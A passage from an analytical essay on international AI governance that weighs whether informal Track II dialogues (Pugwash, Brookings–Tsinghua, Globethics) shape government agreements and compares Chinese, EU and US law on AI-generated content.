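Camelli and de Mooij argue that countries made progress on climate change, migration and health only after they brought scattered initiatives into one framework with annexes. The UN's migration compact is not binding, though, and the Paris climate agreement lets each country choose its own target. These precedents show that nearly every country can agree on a text, but not that the text will constrain them much. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. Since the Dialogue can't negotiate, some other body would have to turn the six annexes into an agreement.

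### An attempt to widen the informal talks

Track II dialogue can include more than a few powers. Globethics, an ethics organisation in Geneva, runs a series called "Track II: Diplomacy for Global AI Safety". According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Roundtable*, the series began in July 2025 with a roundtable on catastrophic risks, which Globethics organised with a Tsinghua institute and an international association for safe AI. The second round took place later that year at Globethics' Global Ethics Forum in Geneva.

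Globethics' *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026) describes three discussions at that forum. In the first, experts discussed AI risks and how to reduce them. The second was about whether AI weakens people's knowledge and ability to think critically. The third was a dinner for experts and delegates from 12 diplomatic missions, including those of South Africa, Bangladesh, Jordan, Panama, China and the EU. Participants across the three included former ministers, parliamentarians, academics, industry staff and civil society groups from India, Indonesia and Latin America.

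A wider group raised problems that have hardly come up in the American-Chinese talks. The report gives the example of language models that treat Arabic dialects as errors and "correct" them into the standard form. An East African ambassador worried about cultural imperialism through algorithms developed elsewhere. Someone from a community project in rural India said people trust technology when developers build it around the community's values and local people can assess it.

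The participants also found that engineering raises a question of representation, because testing whether a system is fair requires someone to express fairness as a number. One industry participant asked, "who defines that belief?" Several participants agreed that private companies should not set these measures.

The participants' recommendations were much less precise than their discussion. They wanted more help for developing countries to take part in AI governance, better AI education, checks on products before adoption, and remedies for harm. The most concrete proposals were a shared system for reporting emerging risks and mandatory frameworks requiring companies to identify any existential risks, and specify how humans will oversee them, before a product goes on sale. Participants complained that the world already had too many AI principles and frameworks, but most of their own recommendations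 are just as general. One participant thought it "almost impossible" to rank the risks, whereas participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety had agreed on five red lines.

The Globethics talks also did little for accountability. The report identifies most speakers only by role, such as "Former Minister". The third round, a panel in Melbourne in November 2025, was more transparent but narrower. Globethics' *Global experts map path forward for AI safety in Melbourne* (2025) names four panellists: two from Australian universities, one from Tsinghua and one from Microsoft.

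### Whether universal forums can be specific

Defenders of small dialogues can reply that a forum open to everyone will settle on general principles. The Dialogue's results mostly support them. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence that the co-chairs observed:

1. AI has great promise for development but also carries risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
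2. Unequal infrastructure, data and skills affect which countries benefit, so more investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Nothing here would help an engineer decide whether an AI system should answer a question about a banned political subject.

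However, the Dialogue had no power to negotiate, so its summary is weak evidence of what universal forums could achieve in a negotiation. The European convention shows that governments can agree on legal duties, although fewer and more similar countries negotiated it, and it leaves each party a lot of discretion. Small dialogues have been specific about cyberattacks and pathogens, but none has published a rule for what an AI system should do when two societies' laws or norms conflict. The vagueness may therefore come more from the subject than from the number of participants.

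The advocates of open forums also disagree about what those forums should decide. The Global Network Initiative report calls for international human rights law to determine which uses of AI are unacceptable, and it lists biometric mass surveillance and some forms of social scoring as examples. The Group of 77 wants "full respect for national sovereignty" and room for each country to make its own policy. A government that runs mass surveillance could support the Group of 77's position while rejecting the report's.

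The dispute is not only between rich and poor countries. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that networks of civil society groups from developing countries called the current AI order illegitimate and demanded a global moratorium on systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including social scoring. Moving the roadmap to the UN would give these groups a public forum, but governments would still have to decide whether local law or human rights come first.

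It might work better for small groups to draft rules and for public bodies to amend and adopt them. ITU reports that Track II statements have already informed official negotiations. Mary Robinson seems comfortable with both small groups and broad participation. Richardson reports that Robinson told a side event at the Dialogue that legitimacy grows as more people participate. She had also signed the Venice statement of the much smaller International Dialogues on AI Safety.

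If private drafts shape official texts, the choice of drafters matters more, because countries that join late tend to argue over the wording of a design that others have already settled. Conveners could reduce this problem by publishing drafts early and inviting objections from countries that hadn't taken part. The discussions would be somewhat less candid, though probably only once participants had something to propose.

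Public bodies also need the United States and China to cooperate. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues. According to the UN panel, they have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Even a text with a universal mandate would therefore have little effect on the most advanced systems if both countries ignored it.

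## Whether informal dialogues change what governments agree

If small groups are going to draft rules for governments or public bodies to adopt, their ideas have to reach officials. Researchers call this transfer. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review for the United States Institute of Peace, defines the term broadly to include effects on other groups and on society. A roadmap would need a narrower kind of transfer, into government policy or official negotiations.

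### How ideas reach officials

Peter Jones, who studies Track II at the University of Ottawa, describes two ways these talks can influence governments in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). Sometimes a participant with good contacts explains an idea to an official, which is why organisers often invite retired senior officials. In other cases, participants later work on official negotiations themselves. Some of the people involved in negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, on both sides, had taken part in Track II talks earlier. Jones doubts that those talks caused the deal, but he is sure they helped, because the negotiators already knew each other and each other's concerns.

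Governments can also feed ideas into informal dialogues. China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that the US side used Track II meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics. It then negotiated through official channels, and Biden and Xi restored the talks at their 2023 summit. This is unusually direct evidence because Beran was one of the officials involved, although she is about to lead a committee that runs Track II dialogues. But the US government used the dialogue to test ideas it already had. That is close to what Jones, in Canadian Government Executive, calls backchannel diplomacy, in which people talk quietly under instructions from their governments. He wants to keep that separate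 from Track II.

Ideas from informal dialogues usually take a long time to influence government policy. *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's study for RAND, divides the process into three stages. First, a small group of influential people pick up new ideas and a common vocabulary. Then the ideas spread to parliaments, journalists, schools and citizens' groups. Finally, a government changes its policy.

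Kaye compared Track II dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. About 750 people, including some 200 from the armed forces, attended the Middle East events in the 1990s. They learned to discuss security in similar terms, and a few of their concepts influenced the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, but the ideas hardly spread beyond the meetings. The South Asian dialogues had more influence. For example, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests after Track II meetings had discussed the measure.

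According to Kaye, ideas often got stuck at the middle stage, when they had to spread to the wider public. An agreement on missile tests can skip that stage because only a few officials and officers have to comply. A roadmap that covers social norms probably can't, because people outside the meetings have to confirm that the norms are theirs.

### Closeness to power and freedom to think

Organisers have to decide how close to government the participants should be. According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who developed an early form of these dialogues in the 1960s, saw no use in inviting officials because they would defend their governments' positions. But USIP's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* advises that unofficial talks work best with some connection to the formal policy process.

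Practitioners call this trade-off the autonomy dilemma. Well-connected people can get officials to listen to an idea, but they are less likely to think of an unusual one. Officials don't know or trust independent people, who may have more original ideas. Jones adds that well-connected people are scarce, so a small elite with similar views can dominate the talks.

Even well-connected participants may find officials unwilling to listen. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, wrote that he more than once had his staff tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with a Track II project. He worried that such projects would confuse others about American policy, though his opinion of them improved after he left office.

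### Why credit is hard to prove

To show that a dialogue changed an agreement, a researcher would have to establish that the participants had the idea before the government did, that somebody took it to a person with power, and that the government would not have done the same thing anyway. Publications and minutes can often show the timing. Evidence of who told whom is patchy because the meetings are private, and researchers mostly have to guess what the government would have done without the dialogue.

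It is hard to tell from statistics whether informal dialogues change what governments agree. Governments tolerate private talks more readily when relations are improving, and improving relations also produce agreements, so talks and agreements would tend to occur together even if the talks had no effect. Researchers also tend to study the famous successes. Fisher and colleagues describe some of the evidence on dialogues as dubious and say there isn't enough evidence on some aspects of the dialogues' effectiveness.

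### Pugwash and the missile defence treaty

The Pugwash Conferences are the most famous success of informal dialogue. They began in 1957 as meetings of elite scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first one. The best-known agreement they may have helped bring about is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the two superpowers agreed to build almost no defences against each other's nuclear missiles.

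American scientists had two arguments for banning missile defences. If one country could shoot down incoming missiles, its rival would build more of them, which would speed up the arms race. And in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike first, because its defences would cope much better with retaliation from a damaged enemy than with a full attack.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the evidence that these arguments reached the Soviet leadership, relying heavily on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The best-supported step is that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. He had met American scientists informally in between, and two Americans who saw him before and after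 thought those meetings explained the change. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, also thinks the large conferences were not enough on their own, and gives much of the credit to a smaller US-Soviet study group in which the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty was the leading American from 1962 to 1975.

It is less certain that the scientists persuaded their leaders. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government. Soviet Pugwash scientists had access to top leaders, including Leonid Brezhnev, but the case study found very little direct evidence of what they said to these leaders, which is unsurprising given Soviet secrecy.

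The timing also makes it harder to credit the informal dialogue. In 1967, three years after the delegation head began to be persuaded, US defence secretary Robert McNamara put the same two arguments to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected them, according to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. Official talks did not begin until November 1969. Either the scientists needed several more years to persuade their leaders, or something else changed the leaders' minds.

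Soviet leaders could have agreed to limit missile defence for several reasons. They could hear the case against it from American officials, and they wanted an arms control success. They may also have concluded that their defences wouldn't work, in which case they gave up very little. The case study's author thinks it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed regardless and that the scientists' concerns were crucial. Kubbig is more confident and credits the two groups with a "major contribution". Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* reports that some Soviet scientists also give them credit, having written in the 1980s that American physicists had convinced their senior colleagues. But they were writing to American scientists, again about missile defence, so they had some reason to be generous.

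Pugwash probably helped, but it had a lot of official support. The US government was already making the same proposal, and Soviet scientists could reach their leaders. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* notes that these scientists influenced policy only as long as they kept the leadership's favour.

This success also differs from what the roadmap's supporters hope for. The Americans arrived with the idea of limiting missile defences already formed and spent years persuading the Soviets to accept it. They did this partly by giving technical reasons, which a Soviet physicist could check, why the limits served Soviet interests. A Chinese and an American expert who disagree about what a chatbot should say on political subjects cannot settle the question by calculation.

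### Seismometers near a Soviet test site

The second Cold War case is better documented. In the 1980s the Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, arguing that verification was not good enough. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted to show that a ban could be adequately verified. Seismic stations can detect underground explosions, so the group proposed that American and Soviet scientists run stations together near each country's main test site.

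*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) is a first-hand account by Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, who presented the plan for joint verification in Moscow on 22 May 1986. By 28 May, Evgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had government approval for the basic idea. The Americans raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the first station opened in Kazakhstan on 9 July. By the end of August, three stations were in place about 200 kilometres from the test site. The Los Angeles Times (1986) called the Soviet approval unprecedented.

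On the day the first station opened, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee passed a resolution, *On building seismic stations* (1986). The committee told the foreign ministry to inform the Americans that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement, and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. It also ordered the propaganda department to publicise the project with an interview in Pravda and a television report from a station.

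There is written proof that a private agreement became Soviet policy within weeks, which is much better evidence than anyone has for Pugwash. But the Soviet leadership already wanted something like it. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985 and announced that verification would not be an obstacle to a test ban. Velikhov had also been Gorbachev's friend since their student days, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science.

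Soviet support also had limits. After resuming testing in February 1987, the Soviet government insisted that the stations shut down around each test, and an official flew in to seal the instruments. It was hard to get the teams back to restart the stations, which were off about half the time in the first weeks.

The project had much less success with the US government. The Reagan administration would let the visiting Soviet seismologists see the proposed sites in Nevada only if they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the administration's preferred way of measuring it. The seismologists refused, so their visas limited them to seven days. They went to California and picked the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

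Official US and Soviet negotiators agreed on new verification procedures for two older treaties that limited nuclear explosions, in talks that van der Vink and Paine date from 1982 to 1990. But those talks started four years before the private project, and the two countries did not agree on a complete ban in that period. The project showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments near its test site, but it could not make the US government want a test ban.

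### A finished plan that no government adopted

The failed Geneva Accord is the closest of these cases to a roadmap. In 2003, a group of well-connected Israelis and Palestinians, acting unofficially, finished this detailed plan for ending their conflict with two states. Fisher and colleagues use it as an example of outcome-focused dialogue, which aims to write proposals that officials can adopt, while relationship-focused dialogue aims mainly to build trust. Israel's government under Ariel Sharon rejected the plan, and more than twenty years later the two sides still have no final agreement.

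The Geneva Accord had influential participants and a specific text, but it failed for lack of an official negotiation that could use the text. The Oslo process of the 1990s also began in Track II, but it turned into official talks. Kaye points out that private channels are often hardest to create when people most need them, because tension discourages governments from listening.

### Brookings, Tsinghua and the nuclear statement

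The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has the best-documented record on AI. In spring 2024, shortly before the first official talks, Brookings listed what the two teams had agreed on since 2019. They agreed that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that weapons that use AI should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction (attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians) and proportionality (harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain).

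This agreement concerns international law that is supposed to bind both countries. The roadmap would require reconciling Chinese law with American law, which the teams did not have to do.

Brookings also suggested subjects for the official talks, including military escalation, attacks on critical infrastructure, pathogens and political deepfakes. When the governments met in Geneva that May, after five years of private Track II meetings, they still had different ideas of the agenda, as Ryan Hass later complained. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the senior technology director of the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Asia Society thought neither delegation had enough technical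 expertise. The channel did not survive the change of US president.

Official diplomacy had more success in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who takes part in military AI dialogues, told KPBS that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the same topic in Track II.

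Shanahan's claim has some support. Brookings published nearly the same principle at least six months before the leaders did, so the participants were not taking credit for an idea after the event. But no public document shows how the principle got from the experts to the leaders. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that both governments already held this view, Track II may only have shown each side that the other would agree to the principle, which is useful but much less than making the agreement possible. For now, that stronger claim rests on Shanahan's own testimony, though he may know of private briefings that would prove more.

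### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi revived the official talks at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. According to Asia Society, China announced the new dialogue as a formal outcome, while the United States at first issued no statement of its own.

The United States and China went further in Washington in September. Besides the incident channel, they agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, as CBS News reported. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the new talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November. The White House announcement did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would disclose, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted.

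Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would each first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to alert each other. He thought one likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

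After that meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives only his account, in which he referred first to "any military decisions" that the technology makes and then to "major" actions and operations. The difference matters because if one country's autonomous weapon killed a single pilot, as in the exercise in Thailand, it might break the broad version of the rule but not the narrow one.

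It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue itself has met. The Reuters report of 21 November describes the two presidents' discussion of AI but no separate session of the dialogue. Bessent had described a regular exchange between technical experts, which is different from a conversation between presidents.

There is little evidence that Track II produced any of this. Military AI, human oversight and threats to infrastructure were on the Brookings–Tsinghua agenda years earlier. Bessent gave his 10 November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues, but this shows only that the organisers have access to senior officials, not that they influenced him. AI agents had also been breaking into websites, which gave both governments an obvious reason of their own to want a hotline. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a Track II dialogue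 on economics, told KPBS that such talks can prepare the ground and gain time but can't make up for a lack of leadership.

The official outcomes since 2024 concern nuclear weapons, military force, accidents and testing, which is roughly what advocates of a narrow agenda wanted. None covers a country's legal code or social norms. So even if Track II dialogues deserve all the credit their participants claim, they have not yet been shown to influence what governments agree about aligning AI systems with different societies' laws and norms.

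### What experts can sign

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records what participants agreed in four days of talks in Beijing in October 2025. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the American side, and Xu Lin, chairman of the China-U.S. Green Fund, led the Chinese side.

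The two delegations recommended official talks on AI safety and testing, an agreement not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and a high-level dialogue on losing control of AI. The rules on who owns data and copyright are the topic closest to the roadmap, since they are ordinary law on which the two countries may differ, but the delegations agreed only that their governments should examine them together.

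The text suggests that a realistic near-term goal is "interoperability of evaluation methods", not uniform standards. An American laboratory and a Chinese one could then understand and use each other's test results, while each government decided what counts as a pass. A supporter of the roadmap could cite this, because a shared way to test whether an AI system follows a rule would work for different rules. But the two sides were considering chemical, biological and nuclear risks, hacking and loss of control, and did not discuss tests of whether AI systems obey the law.

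The participants had trouble even with the word "safety." They noted that the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean both safety and security, does not match what Americans mean by AI security. Experts who meet regularly have to explain this word to each other, so explaining "fairness" or "public order" would probably take much longer.

A year later, the governments had done some of what the delegations asked. They had agreed to official talks on AI, which Bessent expected to cover testing. The delegations had also wanted both countries to move from broad chip restrictions towards permits for uses that don't threaten national security. But in November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. This looks like the pattern in the Cold War cases, in which a recommendation succeeded only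 when it suited a government. Many other people had also recommended official AI talks, so the agreement to hold them is not good evidence that the delegations influenced the governments.

The delegation lists also show how small this circle is. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua signed as a member of the Chinese side and is David Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings dialogue. Graham Webster, on the American side, was Hass's co-author on the 2024 plan for official talks. Such people are valuable because they know each other well, but similar recommendations from two dialogues may be less independent than they look.

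### How independent the participants are

The autonomy dilemma takes a different form in each country. China's foreign ministry relies heavily on outside institutes for advice on AI, according to Asia Society. Xue Lan heads one of these institutes, at Tsinghua, and also chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance. The institute's honorary dean is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing red lines with Xue.

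The Chinese participants in the private meeting also advise their government, which should make it easier for ideas from the meeting to reach officials. Soviet scientists had a similar advantage. But this dual role also makes it hard to tell whether a Chinese participant is offering a personal opinion, reporting what the government thinks, or testing a foreign reaction on its behalf. Any of these can be useful to American participants if they know which one they are hearing.

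Their freedom also depends on the subject. Chinese and American scientists can criticise the safety of AI models without challenging either political system. But a discussion of which laws an AI system should follow would soon turn to censorship. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of online content and algorithms, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Even at a private meeting, a Chinese professor might reasonably avoid suggesting that some speech rules should not apply to AI, because that would question the work of a powerful office.

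Beijing's approval matters at the official level too. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told an audience in October 2026 that it helps to have a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily. Without one, experts can keep talking but will have trouble getting any agency to act.

American participants are freer to disagree with their government, but they may have nobody to report to. A new president replaces the senior officials who received the last set of briefings, as happened after the Geneva talks. Some Track II participants told KPBS that the Trump administration pays less attention to the dialogues than earlier administrations did. Officials can also change within a single administration. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, the new head of the government's main centre for testing AI models, because he had worked at Anthropic. He had been in the job for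 four days. If an official is replaced, a Chinese expert who had spent years building a relationship with them would have to start again.

### Who could carry out an agreement

Even if both leaders wanted an agreement, they would need agencies to carry it out. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who understand advanced AI models are often not the people who can give orders.

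Among US agencies, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency has more power, but it is an intelligence agency, so it would be an awkward partner for China. The Treasury has led preparations for the new dialogue because its secretary, Scott Bessent, handles the trade negotiations, but the department has little experience with AI and his staff is small.

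China's main difficulty is dividing its existing authority among state bodies. The Cyberspace Administration can require security assessments of AI models, other ministries handle industry, planning and policing, and the armed forces have their own channel. The foreign ministry can talk to the Americans but can't direct any of these bodies. China's closest equivalent to the American testing centre is a network of institutes, several of which test models, though the network itself does not.

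These gaps would cause problems for any agreement on AI, but they would be worse for the roadmap. Asia Society's list of relevant agencies covers technology, security, trade and diplomacy. It includes no courts, legislatures or justice ministries, because a hotline doesn't require them. The two governments might agree, for example, that a tenant-screening agent must pass a common test of whether it follows local discrimination law. The American testing centre could perhaps help design the test, but it could not make a company take it. The Treasury does not enforce housing law, much of which is state or city law. In China, the foreign ministry could accept the test on the government's behalf, but it would have to persuade more powerful agencies to apply it.

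## How far legal codes and social norms overlap

The roadmap would be much easier to write if societies wanted the same behaviour from AI systems most of the time. Engineers could then build one set of rules with a short list of local exceptions. If societies disagree about ordinary requests, each needs its own rules and tests, and somebody with the authority to interpret them.

### What official documents have in common

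In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in documents by American and Chinese governments and companies. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and tagged every passage that dealt with a particular risk, such as bias, or a particular way of governing AI, such as licensing, 430 passages in all. They adapted their categories from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents at Georgetown University.

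Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each topic and resolved their disagreements through discussion. They graded the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material showed that the two countries understood the topic in the same way, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

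| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias and discrimination; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
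| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree more about the risks of AI than about how to address them. For example, both want users to have information about the AI systems that affect them, and a 2021 Chinese regulation already requires online services to explain the rules behind their recommendations. But the two countries overlap only weakly on disclosure, meaning actual duties to give information to others.

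Some of the moderate grades also cover quite different practices. Officials in both countries worry about AI and chemical weapons. A Chinese state-linked institute that tested models for this risk classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much more an AI system would help someone make a weapon than the internet already does. A model that repeated widely available facts about a poison might do badly on the Chinese test but pass the American one.

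Siddiqui and colleagues drew four recommendations from the grades:

- The two governments should discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep such models away from criminals and terrorists.
- Technical standards bodies should work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, treating them as matters of ordinary product safety.
- The industry coalition that develops labels for the origin of digital content should involve Chinese companies.
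- Track II dialogues should take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain size or using AI to test other AI.

None of these would have experts compare what an AI system may say about politics or do with personal data. That was partly deliberate, as Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a version for policymakers. They set aside topics too sensitive for the two countries to discuss. This is a sensible way to choose an agenda, but it leaves out the subjects that would be hardest to agree on in a roadmap for local law.

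The grades are also expert judgments, not measurements. The researchers did not calculate how often two people coding the same passage would agree, a common check in such work. They excluded think-tank reports, court decisions, international declarations and state or provincial law. Leaving out court decisions matters a lot for the United States, where judges decide how far the government may regulate speech. The researchers also concede they may have missed common ground in broader laws such as China's Personal Information Protection Law, so the weak grade for privacy may partly reflect the choice of documents.

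The American half of the evidence is also out of date. Nine documents from the federal executive supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the study relies heavily on one of them, Biden's executive order. Donald Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, the same day the policymakers' version came out. The moderate grade for licensing, for instance, rests partly on the order's requirement to report very large training runs.

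### The law now in force

China regulates the content of AI answers far more directly than the EU or the United States does. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prevent obscenity, false information, and content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. They must also prevent discrimination on nine grounds, including faith, sex, region and profession. If a foreign service breaks these rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

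The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, turns these principles into testable requirements. It lists 31 risks, from inciting separatism to leaking trade secrets. A company should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples from its model must be free of all 31 risks.

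The standard also limits refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. Companies are supposed to test this with at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot that avoided Chinese politics would therefore not meet the standard.

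The standard's American translators think it is unclear how far Beijing can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models often. But the authorities do enforce rules on content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign removed more than 5.6 million pieces of unlawful or rule-breaking content and acted against 49,000 accounts. Companies seem to have worked out that these rules matter most to the state. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems* reports that police who inspected AI services in 2026 found that most operators had put their security effort into reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over how data moved.

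The EU's AI Act mostly regulates what people use AI for. It bans a few uses, puts extra duties on "high-risk" ones such as credit assessment, and requires providers to mark AI-generated content. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, adding bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban unintentionally if users can predictably get such images from its system and it has not taken reasonable precautions. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment also postponed the duties for credit assessment and similar uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Member states still largely set their own laws on insult and defamation.

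The United States has no comparable national statute, and its Constitution limits what such a law could contain. The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech in most circumstances, but a private company can build a chatbot that refuses to tell political jokes. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* predicts that courts will apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to rules about the content of chatbot answers. Most rules on privacy, disclosure and age checks would probably face an easier test.

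American courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. After her son's suicide, a mother sued Character Technologies, and a federal court in Orlando was "not prepared" to decide that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled, so the case did not resolve the question. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the Constitution protects many chatbot outputs.

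The courts have been clearer about people who use AI to make political material. Montana banned some AI-generated depictions of candidates in the 60 days before an election. In September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Watters, stopped the state from enforcing this law against a political committee that had sent mailers showing candidates with Pride flags. She objected that the law treated "identically deceptive media differently" depending on whether it attacked or promoted a candidate, as quoted in Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The order protects only the plaintiffs, so the law still applies to everyone else in Montana. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, notes that another federal court struck down California's statute on election deepfakes.

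Laws can differ even when most people share the moral judgment behind them. Hardly anyone defends apps that undress strangers in photographs. The EU banned such systems and described the ban as a justified interference with freedom of expression. Minnesota passed its own ban, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, condemn the apps but consider the law far too broad to be constitutional. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), a judge ruled against xAI in September because the company had waited almost three months to sue, so the ruling does not settle whether a state may ban the technology.

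Protecting children from chatbots is a similar case. China's rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026, and California's main requirements will follow in July 2027. California will bar chatbots from telling minors that they are talking to a human or flattering them excessively. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* objects that nobody can say how much praise is excessive. A Chinese company might find the equivalent limit just as unclear, but it could not challenge the rules under the First Amendment.

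### Three requests in China, Germany and the United States

Suppose people in Shanghai, Berlin and Chicago each ask a chatbot to write a text message that will trick strangers into giving up their card numbers. Fraud is a crime in all three countries, and the chatbot should refuse in all three. It should also help a bank customer who asks how to recognise such messages.

The countries differ in what happens after the refusal. China's 2023 measures require a provider that discovers illegal use to act against the user, for example by suspending the account, and to keep the records and report the use to the authorities. American law does not generally require AI companies to report an attempted fraud, and German law requires people to report only certain serious crimes that others are planning. So even in the easiest case, a rule that covers only the AI's reply would leave out part of what Chinese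 law requires.

Suppose each user asks for a poem ridiculing the head of state. The law in Chicago almost certainly protects the poem. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected a magazine's crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, and the case for protecting mockery of a president is at least as strong.

Germany also protects satire, but less completely. Its criminal code makes it an offence to disparage the federal president, although prosecutors need the president's permission to pursue a case. In 2016 the comedian Jan Böhmermann read an obscene poem about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, on German television. Prosecutors investigated him under an old law that protected foreign heads of state, then dropped the case, and parliament repealed the law. But a civil court in Hamburg barred him from repeating most of the poem. A chatbot in Berlin could safely joke about a president's speeches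 but would need more caution with sexual insults.

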